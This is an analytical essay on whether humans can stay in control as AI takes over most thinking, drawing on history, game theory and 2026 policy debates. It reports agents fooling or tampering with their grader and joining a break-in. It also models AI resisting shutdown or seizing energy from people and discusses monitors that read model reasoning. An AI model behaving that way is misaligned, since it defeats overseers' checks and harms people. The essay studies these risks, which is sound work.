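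British rule in India is the most extreme example of a small minority governing a much larger population. The 1931 census counted about 353 million people in India, which then included Burma. The economic historian Angus Maddison put the number of Britons there at 168,000, or one for every 2,100 people. About 60,000 served in the army and police, and only 4,000 in civil government. Indian princes ruled nearly a quarter of the population on Britain's behalf. If thinking is proportional to numbers, the British did about 0.05% of the thinking in India, yet they held nearly all the highest offices. They ruled without their subjects' consent and had to leave in 1947.

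People can therefore do a small share of the thinking and still keep control. Whether they do depends on why the delegates obey, and on whether those reasons would apply to AI.

### Why delegates obey

Some delegates need what only the principal can give them. In British India, for example, the princes relied on British power to keep their thrones, and Indian soldiers relied on British pay.

Some people who would like to rebel can't easily join forces. In 1857 most of Britain's Bengal Army mutinied, but its Madras and Bombay armies largely stayed loyal, and troops from Punjab helped put the rebellion down. Britain then raised the British share of the army in India from about a sixth to about a third and kept nearly all the artillery in British hands.

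Outsiders may also enforce the rules. A chief executive who ignored a shareholders' vote would be taken to court, and police with no stake in the company would enforce the ruling. Finally, delegates may share the aims of the people they act for, as many doctors and civil servants do, in which case they have little reason to disobey.

Soldiers have taken power from the rulers they served when these conditions failed. Al-Salih Ayyub, a sultan of Egypt, bought boys from the steppes north of the Black Sea and trained them as slave soldiers, called Mamluks. They had no local families and owed him everything, so he trusted them more than free troops. He died in 1249, and the next year they killed his son and heir. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until 1517. Their training had made them loyal to him and to one another, but not to his heir.

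The Janissaries, the Ottoman sultans' elite infantry, also began as enslaved boys. They killed Sultan Osman II in 1622, after he reportedly planned to replace them, and helped depose Selim III in 1807 because he was building a rival army. They never replaced the dynasty, whose name they needed to make their own position legitimate. Mahmud II destroyed them in 1826, after spending years winning over the gunners and the religious leaders.

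| Principal and delegates | Do the delegates need the principal? | Are they divided? | Do others enforce the rules? | Do they share its aims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders and managers | For money and their jobs | Yes, rivals want their jobs | Yes, the courts | Partly |
| Pensioners and officials | For votes, indirectly | Yes | Yes, the courts | Largely |
| Britain and its Indian soldiers | For pay | Mostly | Yes, British troops | Little |
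| Egypt's sultans and the Mamluks | Not after 1249 | No | No | Not with the heir |
| Ottoman sultans and the Janissaries | For legitimacy | Rarely | Not until 1826 | Partly |

A principal can evidently manage without all four conditions. But the fewer that hold, the more depends on the rest.

### Whether AI would meet the same conditions

AI systems need people far more than the Mamluks needed a sultan. People make the chips, repair the power lines and pay for the computing. Robots that could build and maintain other robots would remove much of that dependence, and people may also let it lapse earlier without noticing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation does not by itself permanently disempower people if they keep effective decision rights, ways to replace their delegates and institutions that can revise the arrangement. People could lose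 one of these and keep another. For example, a hospital board might keep the legal right to dismiss an AI system long after the last employee who could do its work has retired.

The engineer Eric Drexler made the best-known case for keeping AI systems divided in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that companies could build very capable AI as many separate services, each with a limited task, budget and time, rather than as one agent with plans of its own. One service might design a bridge, several others might check it for faults, and people would choose among the results. Drexler thought designers could prevent the services from conspiring by training them differently, giving them competing tasks and restricting what they know about one another. A conspiracy would have to include every service in a position to expose it. If each of 100 independent reviewers had a 5%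 chance of exposing a plot, it would stay secret 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰).

Drexler's proposal depends on AI systems being independent, and they may not be. Companies now sell general agents that handle many kinds of work, and services with different names may run on the same few models. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a test at OpenAI that involved roughly 1,200 agents. Many of them spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test suggests that copies given the same task may join in the same misconduct without anyone organising them, though this was far from a revolt. Drexler's proposal could still work, but companies would have to keep their systems separate even when combining them was more profitable.

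Courts and police can enforce the rules against an AI system only while they don't depend on similar systems themselves. The other conditions would matter much less if designers could reliably make AI systems share the aims of the people they serve. To be reliable, the method would have to keep working when those people change. The Mamluks' training worked for the man who paid for it, but it failed the first time they had a new master.

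### Giving AI systems a stake in the law

If AI did most of the policing and judging, people would need another reason to expect their rights to last. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. The systems would then have something to lose if the legal order collapsed.

Their argument starts with a game between people and a capable AI system that has somewhat different goals. Today the system is its owner's property. If its goals overlap with the owner's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the owner should shut it down or retrain it, while the system can achieve its goals only by preventing that. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the situation with these payoffs:

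| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. If people stay peaceful, AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. Attacking is better for AI either way, and the same holds for people. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though each would get 3,000 if both stayed peaceful.

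A legal ban on deleting AI systems might not be enough to prevent this. Suppose the ban made people treat a peaceful AI better, so that AI got 1,500 and people got 3,500 when people exploited it. AI would then do better by obeying. But if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such transfer would work. People would have to hand over more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving AI alone. AI systems would also have reason to doubt a promise of better treatment, because people would give something up each time they kept it.

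Trade is different because both sides gain from each deal. An AI system might supply a vaccine formula in return for computing time, and thousands of such deals could be worth more than anything either side could seize. Suppose AI could take human property worth 100 but would lose 20 in the fight, for a gain of 80. If trade with people were worth 5 a year to AI, and it discounted future gains at 5% a year, all future trade would be worth 5 / 0.05 = 100, more than it would gain by attacking. If trade were worth only 1 a year, the total would be 20, and AI would gain more by attacking.

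The proposal therefore requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people might, even if AI were better at every job. They imagine a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour, giving up $500 in fees. An accountant needs a full hour but charges only $300, so the lawyer saves $200 by hiring the slower worker. Similarly, an AI system short of chips might pay people to look after its servers so that it could use the chips for work it valued more.

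The risk to people depends heavily on which resource is scarce. People don't need AI chips to live, but they do need energy. If energy were scarce, Salib and Goldstein write, AI would have a strong incentive to seize it and "let humans starve in the dark". The 100 watts that keep a resting person alive would run six coding agents on the most efficient chips in Artificial Analysis' benchmark. A shortage of land could cause the same conflict.

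Even a lasting peace might leave people with very little. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war between people and AI would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each would get 40% on average from fighting, so it should accept any settlement that gave it more. But if AI had a 99% chance of winning, it would get 79.2% on average and people only 0.8%. Both sides would then do better under a treaty that gave AI 99% and people 1% than by going to war.

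Salib and Goldstein don't think legal rights are a complete solution. With contracts in place, peace is stable in their game, but mutual attack is also stable if each side expects the other to attack. They see the law partly as a signal that people intend to cooperate. They would attach duties to these rights, so that an AI system could lose its property rights if it used its wealth to become more dangerous. They also oppose giving AI systems a right to copy themselves, since many copies acting together could remove the incentive for peace. Their proposal depends on AI systems staying divided as well as gaining from trade.

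People would also no longer own everything, and AI systems that reinvested all their income would own a growing share.

### Gradual disempowerment

The main objection to relying on ownership and law is that both depend on people being useful. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, states and cultures serve human needs reasonably well, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. Kulveit and colleagues think the unintended influence may be the larger one, and that we overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

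People matter to the economy as workers and customers. Consumer spending is about 70% of US output, and most consumers get their money by working. If AI replaces their work, they lose their ability to strike and much of their spending power. This could happen even if no company wants it, because a company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to a rival that doesn't. Students may also stop learning skills that AI is about to acquire, which would make the switch to AI more necessary.

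Governments have had similar reasons to pay attention to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive partly because they needed their citizens' taxes and military service. A country that wanted productive workers had to build schools. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to shoot at a crowd that includes their relatives. AI could supply the tax revenue, run government offices and staff the security forces, and might detect a protest before it began.

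Culture also depends on people, because a belief that destroyed every community that held it would disappear with them. This limits how harmful a lasting belief can be. But AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas, so an idea could spread because it suited those systems, even if it harmed people. An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

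A loss in one area can weaken the others. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying for fewer restrictions, as tobacco companies did for cigarettes. Remedies can also backfire. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, people could go on buying things, but they would depend on the government's payments while it no longer depended on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the arrangement relies on the state staying responsive to citizens as its reasons to do so disappear.

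Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people live well, perhaps better than now, but have little say in where society is going. In absolute disempowerment, they can't reliably get food, land or energy, because AI-run businesses outbid them.

The argument is persuasive about incentives, but being useful has never been enough to give people influence. Britain needed Indian taxpayers and soldiers but gave most of them no vote, and slave owners depended on the work of people they denied freedom. Workers gained influence when they could withhold their work together, and they won rights partly through unions, elections and campaigns that changed what others thought was fair. If usefulness is only one of several sources of influence, losing it does less damage than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. However, strikes and tax revolts only work if someone needs the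 work or the taxes.

It is also unclear whom the economy would serve once it stopped serving people. If people still owned all the companies, production would follow the owners' wishes. The economy could drift away from all human wishes only if AI systems controlled wealth of their own, or if competition forced owners to reinvest everything they earned. Otherwise it would drift towards the wishes of a few people.

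*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, says they also assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. But that progress might be interrupted. Customers who lost their wages would stop buying many of the products whose sales fund AI, and angry voters could block new data centres while their votes still counted. Such resistance is most likely to work early, while governments still need the people resisting.

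### What oil states show

Oil states get much of their money from oil rather than from their citizens' work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) use these states to predict how AI would affect politics. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power through votes or revolt. A state funded by oil has less reason to educate its people or listen to them, and one funded by AI would have even less, because oil runs out and still takes some workers to extract.

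Oil states have turned out very differently from one another. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had a single autocrat in power for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained in extreme poverty.

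Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to what rulers thought they had to do to stay in power. Oman's sultan began to expand public services while fighting a rebellion in the province of Dhofar. If fear of revolt made him generous, the outlook with AI is worse than the survival figures suggest, because a ruler with automated police and soldiers would have less to fear.

Norway is the best counterexample. Its government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each citizen. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already quite democratic avoided the damage. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, observes that resource-rich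 countries grew more slowly on average, but that "for every Nigeria or Venezuela there is a Norway or a Botswana."

Most published studies find that oil harms democracy on average, but some credible ones find no effect, or an effect only in certain places or after the price rises of the 1970s. Drago and Laine's example of the Democratic Republic of Congo is weaker evidence. They point to $24 trillion of minerals beneath a very poor country, but those minerals are untapped, so they have brought in no money.

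Norway shows that institutions can hold when a government has a large income that doesn't depend on its citizens' work. But about 70% of Norway's revenue comes from other sources, and Norwegians still staff its army, courts and hospitals, so it isn't evidence that institutions would hold if the government needed nobody. No oil state has come near that point. Drago and Laine suggest watching for it by tracking the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on companies, which was 11.5% in the average rich country in 2022. If taxes on AI companies pushed that share towards the 75% that Saudi Arabia gets from oil, governments would have much less financial reason to care how their citizens were doing.

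### A model of people and AI evolving together

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would depend on people and so treat them kindly. Lo and Zhao test this idea with a mathematical model. Companies copy the AI systems that attract money and attention, and drop the rest. Behaviour that helps a family of models spread therefore becomes more common, whether or not any system intends it.

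In the model, each AI copy either spends a fraction c of its resources on helping people or spends everything on spreading further. In each generation, meaning one cycle of training and deployment, there is a probability p that a failure hits every copy in the family at once. The copies then need restoring. People restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. Copies can also restore themselves, and q is their capacity to do so relative to people's. If people give no other rewards, the families that grow fastest in the long run are those in which the helpful fraction of copies is

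x = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + q) / (2s − 1),

for any s above one half, with x set to 0 or 1 if the formula goes outside that range.

Helping people slows a family's growth in good times but improves its chance of recovery after a failure. Suppose the chance of failure is 2%, helping reduces a copy's growth by 10%, people always recognise helpful copies, and AI can't repair itself. Then x, the share of copies that help, is 0.02 / 0.10 = 20%. If people recognise helpful copies only 90% of the time, x falls to 8%, and if they do so less than about 86% of the time, no helpful behaviour survives. Even with perfect recognition, helpful behaviour disappears once AI's capacity for self-repair reaches about a fifth of people's. The dependence Butler described therefore protects people only if they know which systems deserve their help, and it can stop working well before AI is fully independent.

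Some helpful behaviour may also be too little to keep the human population from eventually shrinking. If an unhelpful copy does half as much harm as a helpful one does good, and AI's influence on people keeps growing, at least a third of the copies must be helpful to prevent this. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in when the failures happened, and helpful behaviour rose above the required level within ten human generations in 52% of them. The result is better if AI can't repair itself at all, because people's ability to restore AI declines as they do, so AI can't drive them to extinction without endangering itself.

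People's own behaviour can undo this protection. Working out which systems are helpful takes effort, while everyone shares the benefit, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. Punishing unhelpful systems can also fail. In one example, people misjudge a tenth of all copies and cut the spread of those they judge unhelpful. Truly helpful systems do best only if that cut is between 12% and 56%. Systems that ignore people do best if the cut is smaller, and systems that merely look helpful do better if it is larger, because people never punish them by mistake.

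As Lo and Zhao say, these numbers aren't forecasts. The parameters are hard to estimate, and x changes if we redefine how long a generation lasts. The model assumes that unhelpful AI reduces human population growth, without describing how, and it has no companies, courts or governments. That last omission matters because in practice companies do most of the restoring, and they restore the products that sell. A product that made its owner rich and everyone else worse off would count as unhelpful in the model, but its owner would probably keep it repaired.

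### What the replies require

The simplest reply to Kulveit and colleagues and to Drago and Laine is that people keep their legal rights when they stop being economically useful. A woman with severe dementia can't work, strike or understand the deed to her house, but she still owns the house, and a court will protect her against a relative who tries to take it. Rich countries also spend large sums on people who will never repay them.

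This reply depends on enforcers who will act for people who can offer them nothing. Judges and police officers do so today partly because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. AI systems don't have parents or grow old, so they would need another reason, either aims that match people's or their own interest in upholding the law. Salib and Goldstein's proposal might give them that interest, because if AI systems held property under the same rules as people, taking people's property would set a precedent that could put other AI systems' property at risk.

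History suggests that such precedents are weak when groups are easy to tell apart. Between 1887 and 1934, the land held by Native Americans shrank from 138 million acres to 48 million, largely under an act of Congress, while settlers' property remained secure. Being useful does not guarantee protection either. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian who describes how the Inquisition in Portugal seized the assets of wealthy merchants with Jewish ancestry, although this damaged the country's trade and made foreign merchants reluctant to deal with it. Rights lasted better where their holders also had votes, courts willing to hear them or allies who could cause trouble.

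Another reply is that people would have AI on their side. A faithful assistant could read every new law, explain how it would affect its user, find others with the same interest and help them bargain. People who couldn't follow an AI-run economy themselves could rely on it as a client relies on an excellent lawyer. This would answer much of what Kulveit and colleagues say about complexity, since people wouldn't have to understand the system to influence it.

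For this to work, the assistants must serve their users' interests, not those of the companies that make them. They must also be good enough to compete with the systems that large organisations use. Someone with one assistant might do badly against a company with a million. Even if every assistant served its user well, users as a group could end up worse off. Each assistant might correctly advise its user to automate before a competitor did, though all the users would have preferred that nobody automate. Assistants could help negotiate an agreement to prevent this, but somebody would have to enforce it.

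Both replies are strongest while people still have other kinds of power. Voters who do most of the work can insist on strong property rights and loyal assistants, but once their work is not needed, they might have to ask for them. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that institutional solutions alone won't be stable, because the incentives would keep working against them.

### Control by humanity or by a few owners

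Asking whether humans stay in charge leaves open which humans. For Chin and colleagues, control is always relative to who holds it. If five companies with ten directors each ran the world's AI, and the AI obeyed them perfectly, humans would be in charge, but only 50 of them, or about one person in every 160 million.

Drago and Laine expect control to concentrate in the companies that build AI, the states where they are based, and the suppliers of chips, robots and electricity. Perfectly aligned AI would protect its owners from disobedience, but it could make this concentration more dangerous for everyone else by removing the people who might refuse orders. A would-be dictator today needs thousands of people to obey, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but the special forces they were counting on refused to storm the Russian parliament,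 and the coup collapsed within three days. Automated forces that fully shared their owner's aims would have carried out the order.

The owners' position would depend on the same conditions as everyone else's. A company's directors control its AI because a state enforces the company's ownership of it, and that state could seize the data centres if it had the forces to do so. Rival companies and governments might limit one another's power, which would give ordinary people some room to bargain. But an owner with a decisive lead and its own forces would have little need to bargain.

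Chin and colleagues also summarise three forms of disempowerment set out by the philosopher Adam Bales. AI systems could exercise power over people (domination), undermine people's ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the main part in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). A small group of owners could do all three to everyone else through AI systems that never disobeyed them. The citizens might prosper, as many Omanis did under a sultan they couldn't vote out, but only for as long as the owners chose to provide for them.

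Proof that AI systems always obeyed their owners would refute the claim that nobody will be in charge, but it would not show whether most people could change a law, dismiss a leader or refuse to sell their land. To find that out, we would have to see what happens when a large majority wants something that the owners of the AI systems don't.

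## Proposed responses: slower growth, stronger humans, or handing over control

Proposed responses to the falling human share of intelligence address different steps of Musk's argument. Limiting AI would slow the growth that makes the share fall, and brain implants would raise the human part of the total. Reserving certain decisions for people would let them keep power while AI did most of the thinking. Musk, like advocates of a voluntary handover, accepts that AI will be in control and aims to make sure that it rules well.

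### A shared limit on ability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to those that didn't.

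The two men used to be more pessimistic about restraint. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. A limit is less drastic than a ban, but someone would still have to detect any company that secretly trained a model beyond it.

A limit also needs a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its log-perplexity over N tokens is

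L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better.

Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict. Following a proof, for example, helps a model predict its last line. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity, which falls as prediction improves, of about 0.99. GPT-4 reached about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to stay above an agreed log-perplexity until they can understand and monitor AI much better. They might, for instance, need a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning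 for signs of misconduct.

Scores from different companies aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which makes each token easier to predict (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 133 tokens and the other into 180. If the first scores 0.80, the second scores 0.80 × 133 / 180 ≈ 0.59. An auditor could fix this by measuring perplexity per character.

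A harder problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, not the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity) but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 might have allowed most of that progress.

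Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of perplexity, as reported in the Chinese news article *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Perplexity misses the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Companies could make the score worse without making the model weaker, and they would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to give a model the wrong aims. He would also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

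The best available estimate suggests the limit would still slow progress considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best models overall. A ten-point gain would therefore take about 17 months under a limit instead of nine. Ivanov cautions that this may not carry over to the leading companies, which might put far more effort into reinforcement learning if it were the only route left.

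In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support such a limit on balance, even though companies could try to game it. For example, a model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They expect competent auditors to catch such crude tricks. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, so that AI could improve very quickly if the limit ended or one company broke it. They would therefore restrict research on pre-training algorithms too.

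### More copies under the limit

None of these measures limits how many copies of a model companies can run, and a limit on model ability could make the human share fall faster. Companies have mostly used better software to run more capable models. If a limit blocked more capable models, companies could run more copies instead, and the number of agents might grow about 22-fold a year rather than fivefold. Starting from 140 million AI jobs at the end of 2027, AI would then match human working hours in about one year instead of two.

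That is probably too fast, because some past price cuts came from using a large new model to train a small cheap one, and a limit would slow that down. But the example shows that a limit would affect the two dangers in Musk's argument differently. Takeover by a brilliant machine would become less likely, but people would still have an enormous amount of work to check and might lose their jobs just as soon.

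Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead restrict the computing power companies use to improve AI. They would not restrict outside customers' access, partly because that access spreads power. A company that had split its chips evenly between research and customers could then give them all to customers, doubling the number of AI copies at work. If every company did this, AI would match humanity about five months sooner, assuming fivefold growth a year. To stop the human share from falling, governments would have to limit the total amount of work AI does, and so give up much of what people want from it.

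### Raising the human side

Musk has long wanted to strengthen people instead. In a 2018 interview covered in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that humans must merge with machines. His company Neuralink would connect the brain to a computer through tiny electrodes, giving people "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence" in about a decade. He also hoped this would keep governments and large corporations from monopolizing digital intelligence.

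Suppose it worked, and everyone on Earth could do ten times as much thinking. AI would have to grow by another factor of ten to match humanity, which would take

ln(10) / ln(g)

more years, where g is again the factor by which AI thinking grows each year. The table shows the delay for gains of different sizes.

| Gain for every person | AI grows 25-fold a year | 5-fold | 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
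| Twofold | 0.2 years | 0.4 years | 0.8 years |
| Tenfold | 0.7 years | 1.4 years | 2.5 years |
| Thousandfold | 2.1 years | 4.3 years | 7.5 years |

The date when humans fall below 1% would move by the same amount. If only one person in a hundred got the tenfold gain, total human thinking would rise by 9%, and the delay at fivefold growth would be about 20 days. Enhancement could keep the human share steady only if human thinking kept growing as fast as AI's.

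A faster link to a computer may not help people think faster. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people take in about a billion bits a second through their senses but act on only about 10. A good typist, for example, hits ten keys a second, and each letter carries about one bit because English is so predictable. Other skilled tasks gave similar rates. Zheng and Meister concluded that the brain is the bottleneck, and that Musk could get the same speed from a telephone as from an implant. In 2024 Neuralink's first patient, who is paralysed, controlled a cursor at 8 bits a second, against about 10 for the company's engineers using a mouse. The implant helped him greatly, but it only brought him close to ordinary human speed.

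Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected that the brain handles far more than 10 bits a second when it controls the body, mostly without our noticing. They are probably right about walking and catching a ball, but supervising AI takes deliberate thought, and the 10-bit figure applies to that. Future implants might speed up thinking itself, though nobody has shown how.

Ten bits a second is plenty for giving orders, since it lets a person pick one of 1,024 options every second. The difficulty is knowing which one to pick. AI advisers could help with that without surgery, but their thinking counts as AI's in the formula for the human share. Good advisers would therefore lower the human share while making people better at getting what they want, provided the advice was honest.

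### Decisions that only people can make

A country could let AI do nearly all its work and still require people to approve any use of force, new law or constitutional change. Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, warns that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines. Reserving the most important ones for people would take very little human thinking. If the 650 members of Britain's House of Commons each worked 2,000 hours a year and together passed 50 acts, they could spend 26,000 hours on each act, however much thinking AI did elsewhere.

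But a veto can survive in law long after people stop using it. British monarchs can still refuse to sign a bill, but none has since Queen Anne did in 1708, on her ministers' advice. Ministers often make more than a thousand regulations a year, and the Commons can reject many of them, but it last rejected one in 1979. An unused veto may still work because ministers avoid proposing what Parliament would reject, but it stops working once they no longer expect a refusal.

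People who depend on AI for advice might also approve whatever it steers them toward without noticing. Suppose there are a million ways to write a tax law, and an AI adviser presents two of them. Picking one option from a million takes about 20 bits of information, and legislators supply only one of those bits when they choose between the two. They have a real choice only if they can ask for other options and someone who doesn't rely on the same adviser can tell them what is missing.

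A veto also requires a way to check the machine's warning and enough time to do so, as two military cases show. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have used more missiles and because ground radar showed nothing. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. A human made the final decision in both cases, but only Petrov had a second source of information and a reason to doubt the first in time to use them.

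People must also be able to refuse an AI's plan without causing too much harm. Suppose approving a bad plan would cause 1,000 units of harm. If refusing any plan causes 10 units, people should refuse whenever the chance that the plan is bad exceeds 1%. If refusing would shut down a power grid that only the AI can run, and so cause 900 units, they should refuse only when the chance exceeds 90%. A human veto therefore weakens as society comes to depend on AI, even if the law stays the same and the AI's advice is honest. To keep the veto strong, governments would have to pay for alternatives they seldom use, such as staff who can run the grid by hand.

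Reserving important decisions for people would also do little about harm that builds up through millions of ordinary ones, such as whom to hire or what to show a child. And if AI decides which cases are important enough to send to people, it controls what they can veto.

### Musk's curious AI

Musk would rather rely on AI's goals. He told Fox News in 2023 that an AI trying to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it. One clear advantage over the other proposals is that this could still work when people are too weak to enforce anything.

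But many biologists find chimpanzees fascinating, and people still don't try to expand the animals' range, as Patel objected. Curiosity evidently isn't enough to make the stronger party share its land. An AI also wouldn't need many people to satisfy its curiosity about them. A survey of about 9,600 randomly chosen people can measure opinion to within one percentage point, whether the population is a million or eight billion. A defender could say that a living civilisation keeps producing things no sample could contain, but a curious AI might also want to see how that civilisation responds to a famine, just as scientists who are deeply interested in mice run experiments on them. For people to be safe, an AI would have to care about what they want as well as find them interesting.

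Developers would also have to instil the right values and make them last. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" after the company changed its instructions. xAI apologised and reversed the change. A capable system with more deeply ingrained values might be harder to corrupt, but developers would also have more trouble fixing those values if they were wrong.

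Musk seems to expect less for humanity than he once did. According to *Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (Parekh, 2026), he feared in 2015 that people would end up as AI's pet Labradors, but this year he accepted the idea.

### The case for handing over

Some people who work on AI safety think humanity should deliberately give AI control. The blogger Scott Alexander defended this idea, called "handoverism", in October 2026. According to Parekh, Alexander distinguishes it from "successionism", the view that AI should replace humans as rulers even at humans' expense. Supporters of handoverism still put human interests first but conclude that well-aligned AI would serve those interests better than humans could.

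Alexander describes several versions, including "Night Watchman" and "President Claude". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) takes him to prefer the one called "God", in which people ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit once they are satisfied that it is fully aligned. Teslo, a scientist who had just moved to San Francisco, found such views surprisingly common there. She estimates that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the AI companies holds some version of them. Some people are resigned to this outcome rather than keen on it. One employee of a large AI company told her that it wasn't his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying.

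The best argument for a handover is that the likely alternatives, rule by a few owners or gradual disempowerment, may be worse than rule by an AI that cared about everyone. People already give some power to institutions they can't easily overrule, such as independent central banks, because they expect better results. And if people value governing themselves, an AI that cared about them would let them do so wherever it could.

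That last point makes the proposal attractive, but it also makes the outcome depend entirely on getting the AI right. Teslo doubts anyone could ever establish that the AI was benevolent. People might be convinced and still be wrong, and after a full handover they couldn't correct the mistake.

Some invented numbers make the disagreement about reversibility clearer. Let rule by a good AI be worth 100, continued human rule 60 and rule by a bad AI nothing, with a 70% chance that the AI is good. A permanent handover is then worth 70 on average, which beats human rule. Now suppose people could take control back, and would manage it in 90% of the cases where the AI turned out bad. The handover would be worth

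70 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 60 ≈ 86.

Keeping a way to take back control is clearly better in this example. The argument for a permanent handover is that anyone able to take control back for humanity could also take it for themselves. If the chance of someone doing so were above about 19% and the result were worth nothing, a permanent handover would be better. A bad AI might also behave well until nobody could remove it. The 90% would then fall towards zero, and a trial period would be hardly any safer than a permanent handover.

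### Consent

Even a handover that turned out well would need consent. Teslo asks what part the consent of most of humanity would play, and what democracy would mean afterwards. A worldwide referendum would be a better basis than a decision by one company, but the losing side and everyone born later would have to live under the result. Constitutions also bind later generations, though most can be amended. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that the law should not enforce a contract in which a person sells himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that is the reason for respecting his choice. Mill's objection is to giving up all later choices, so it applies even if an AI ruler is kind and does not resemble a slave owner.

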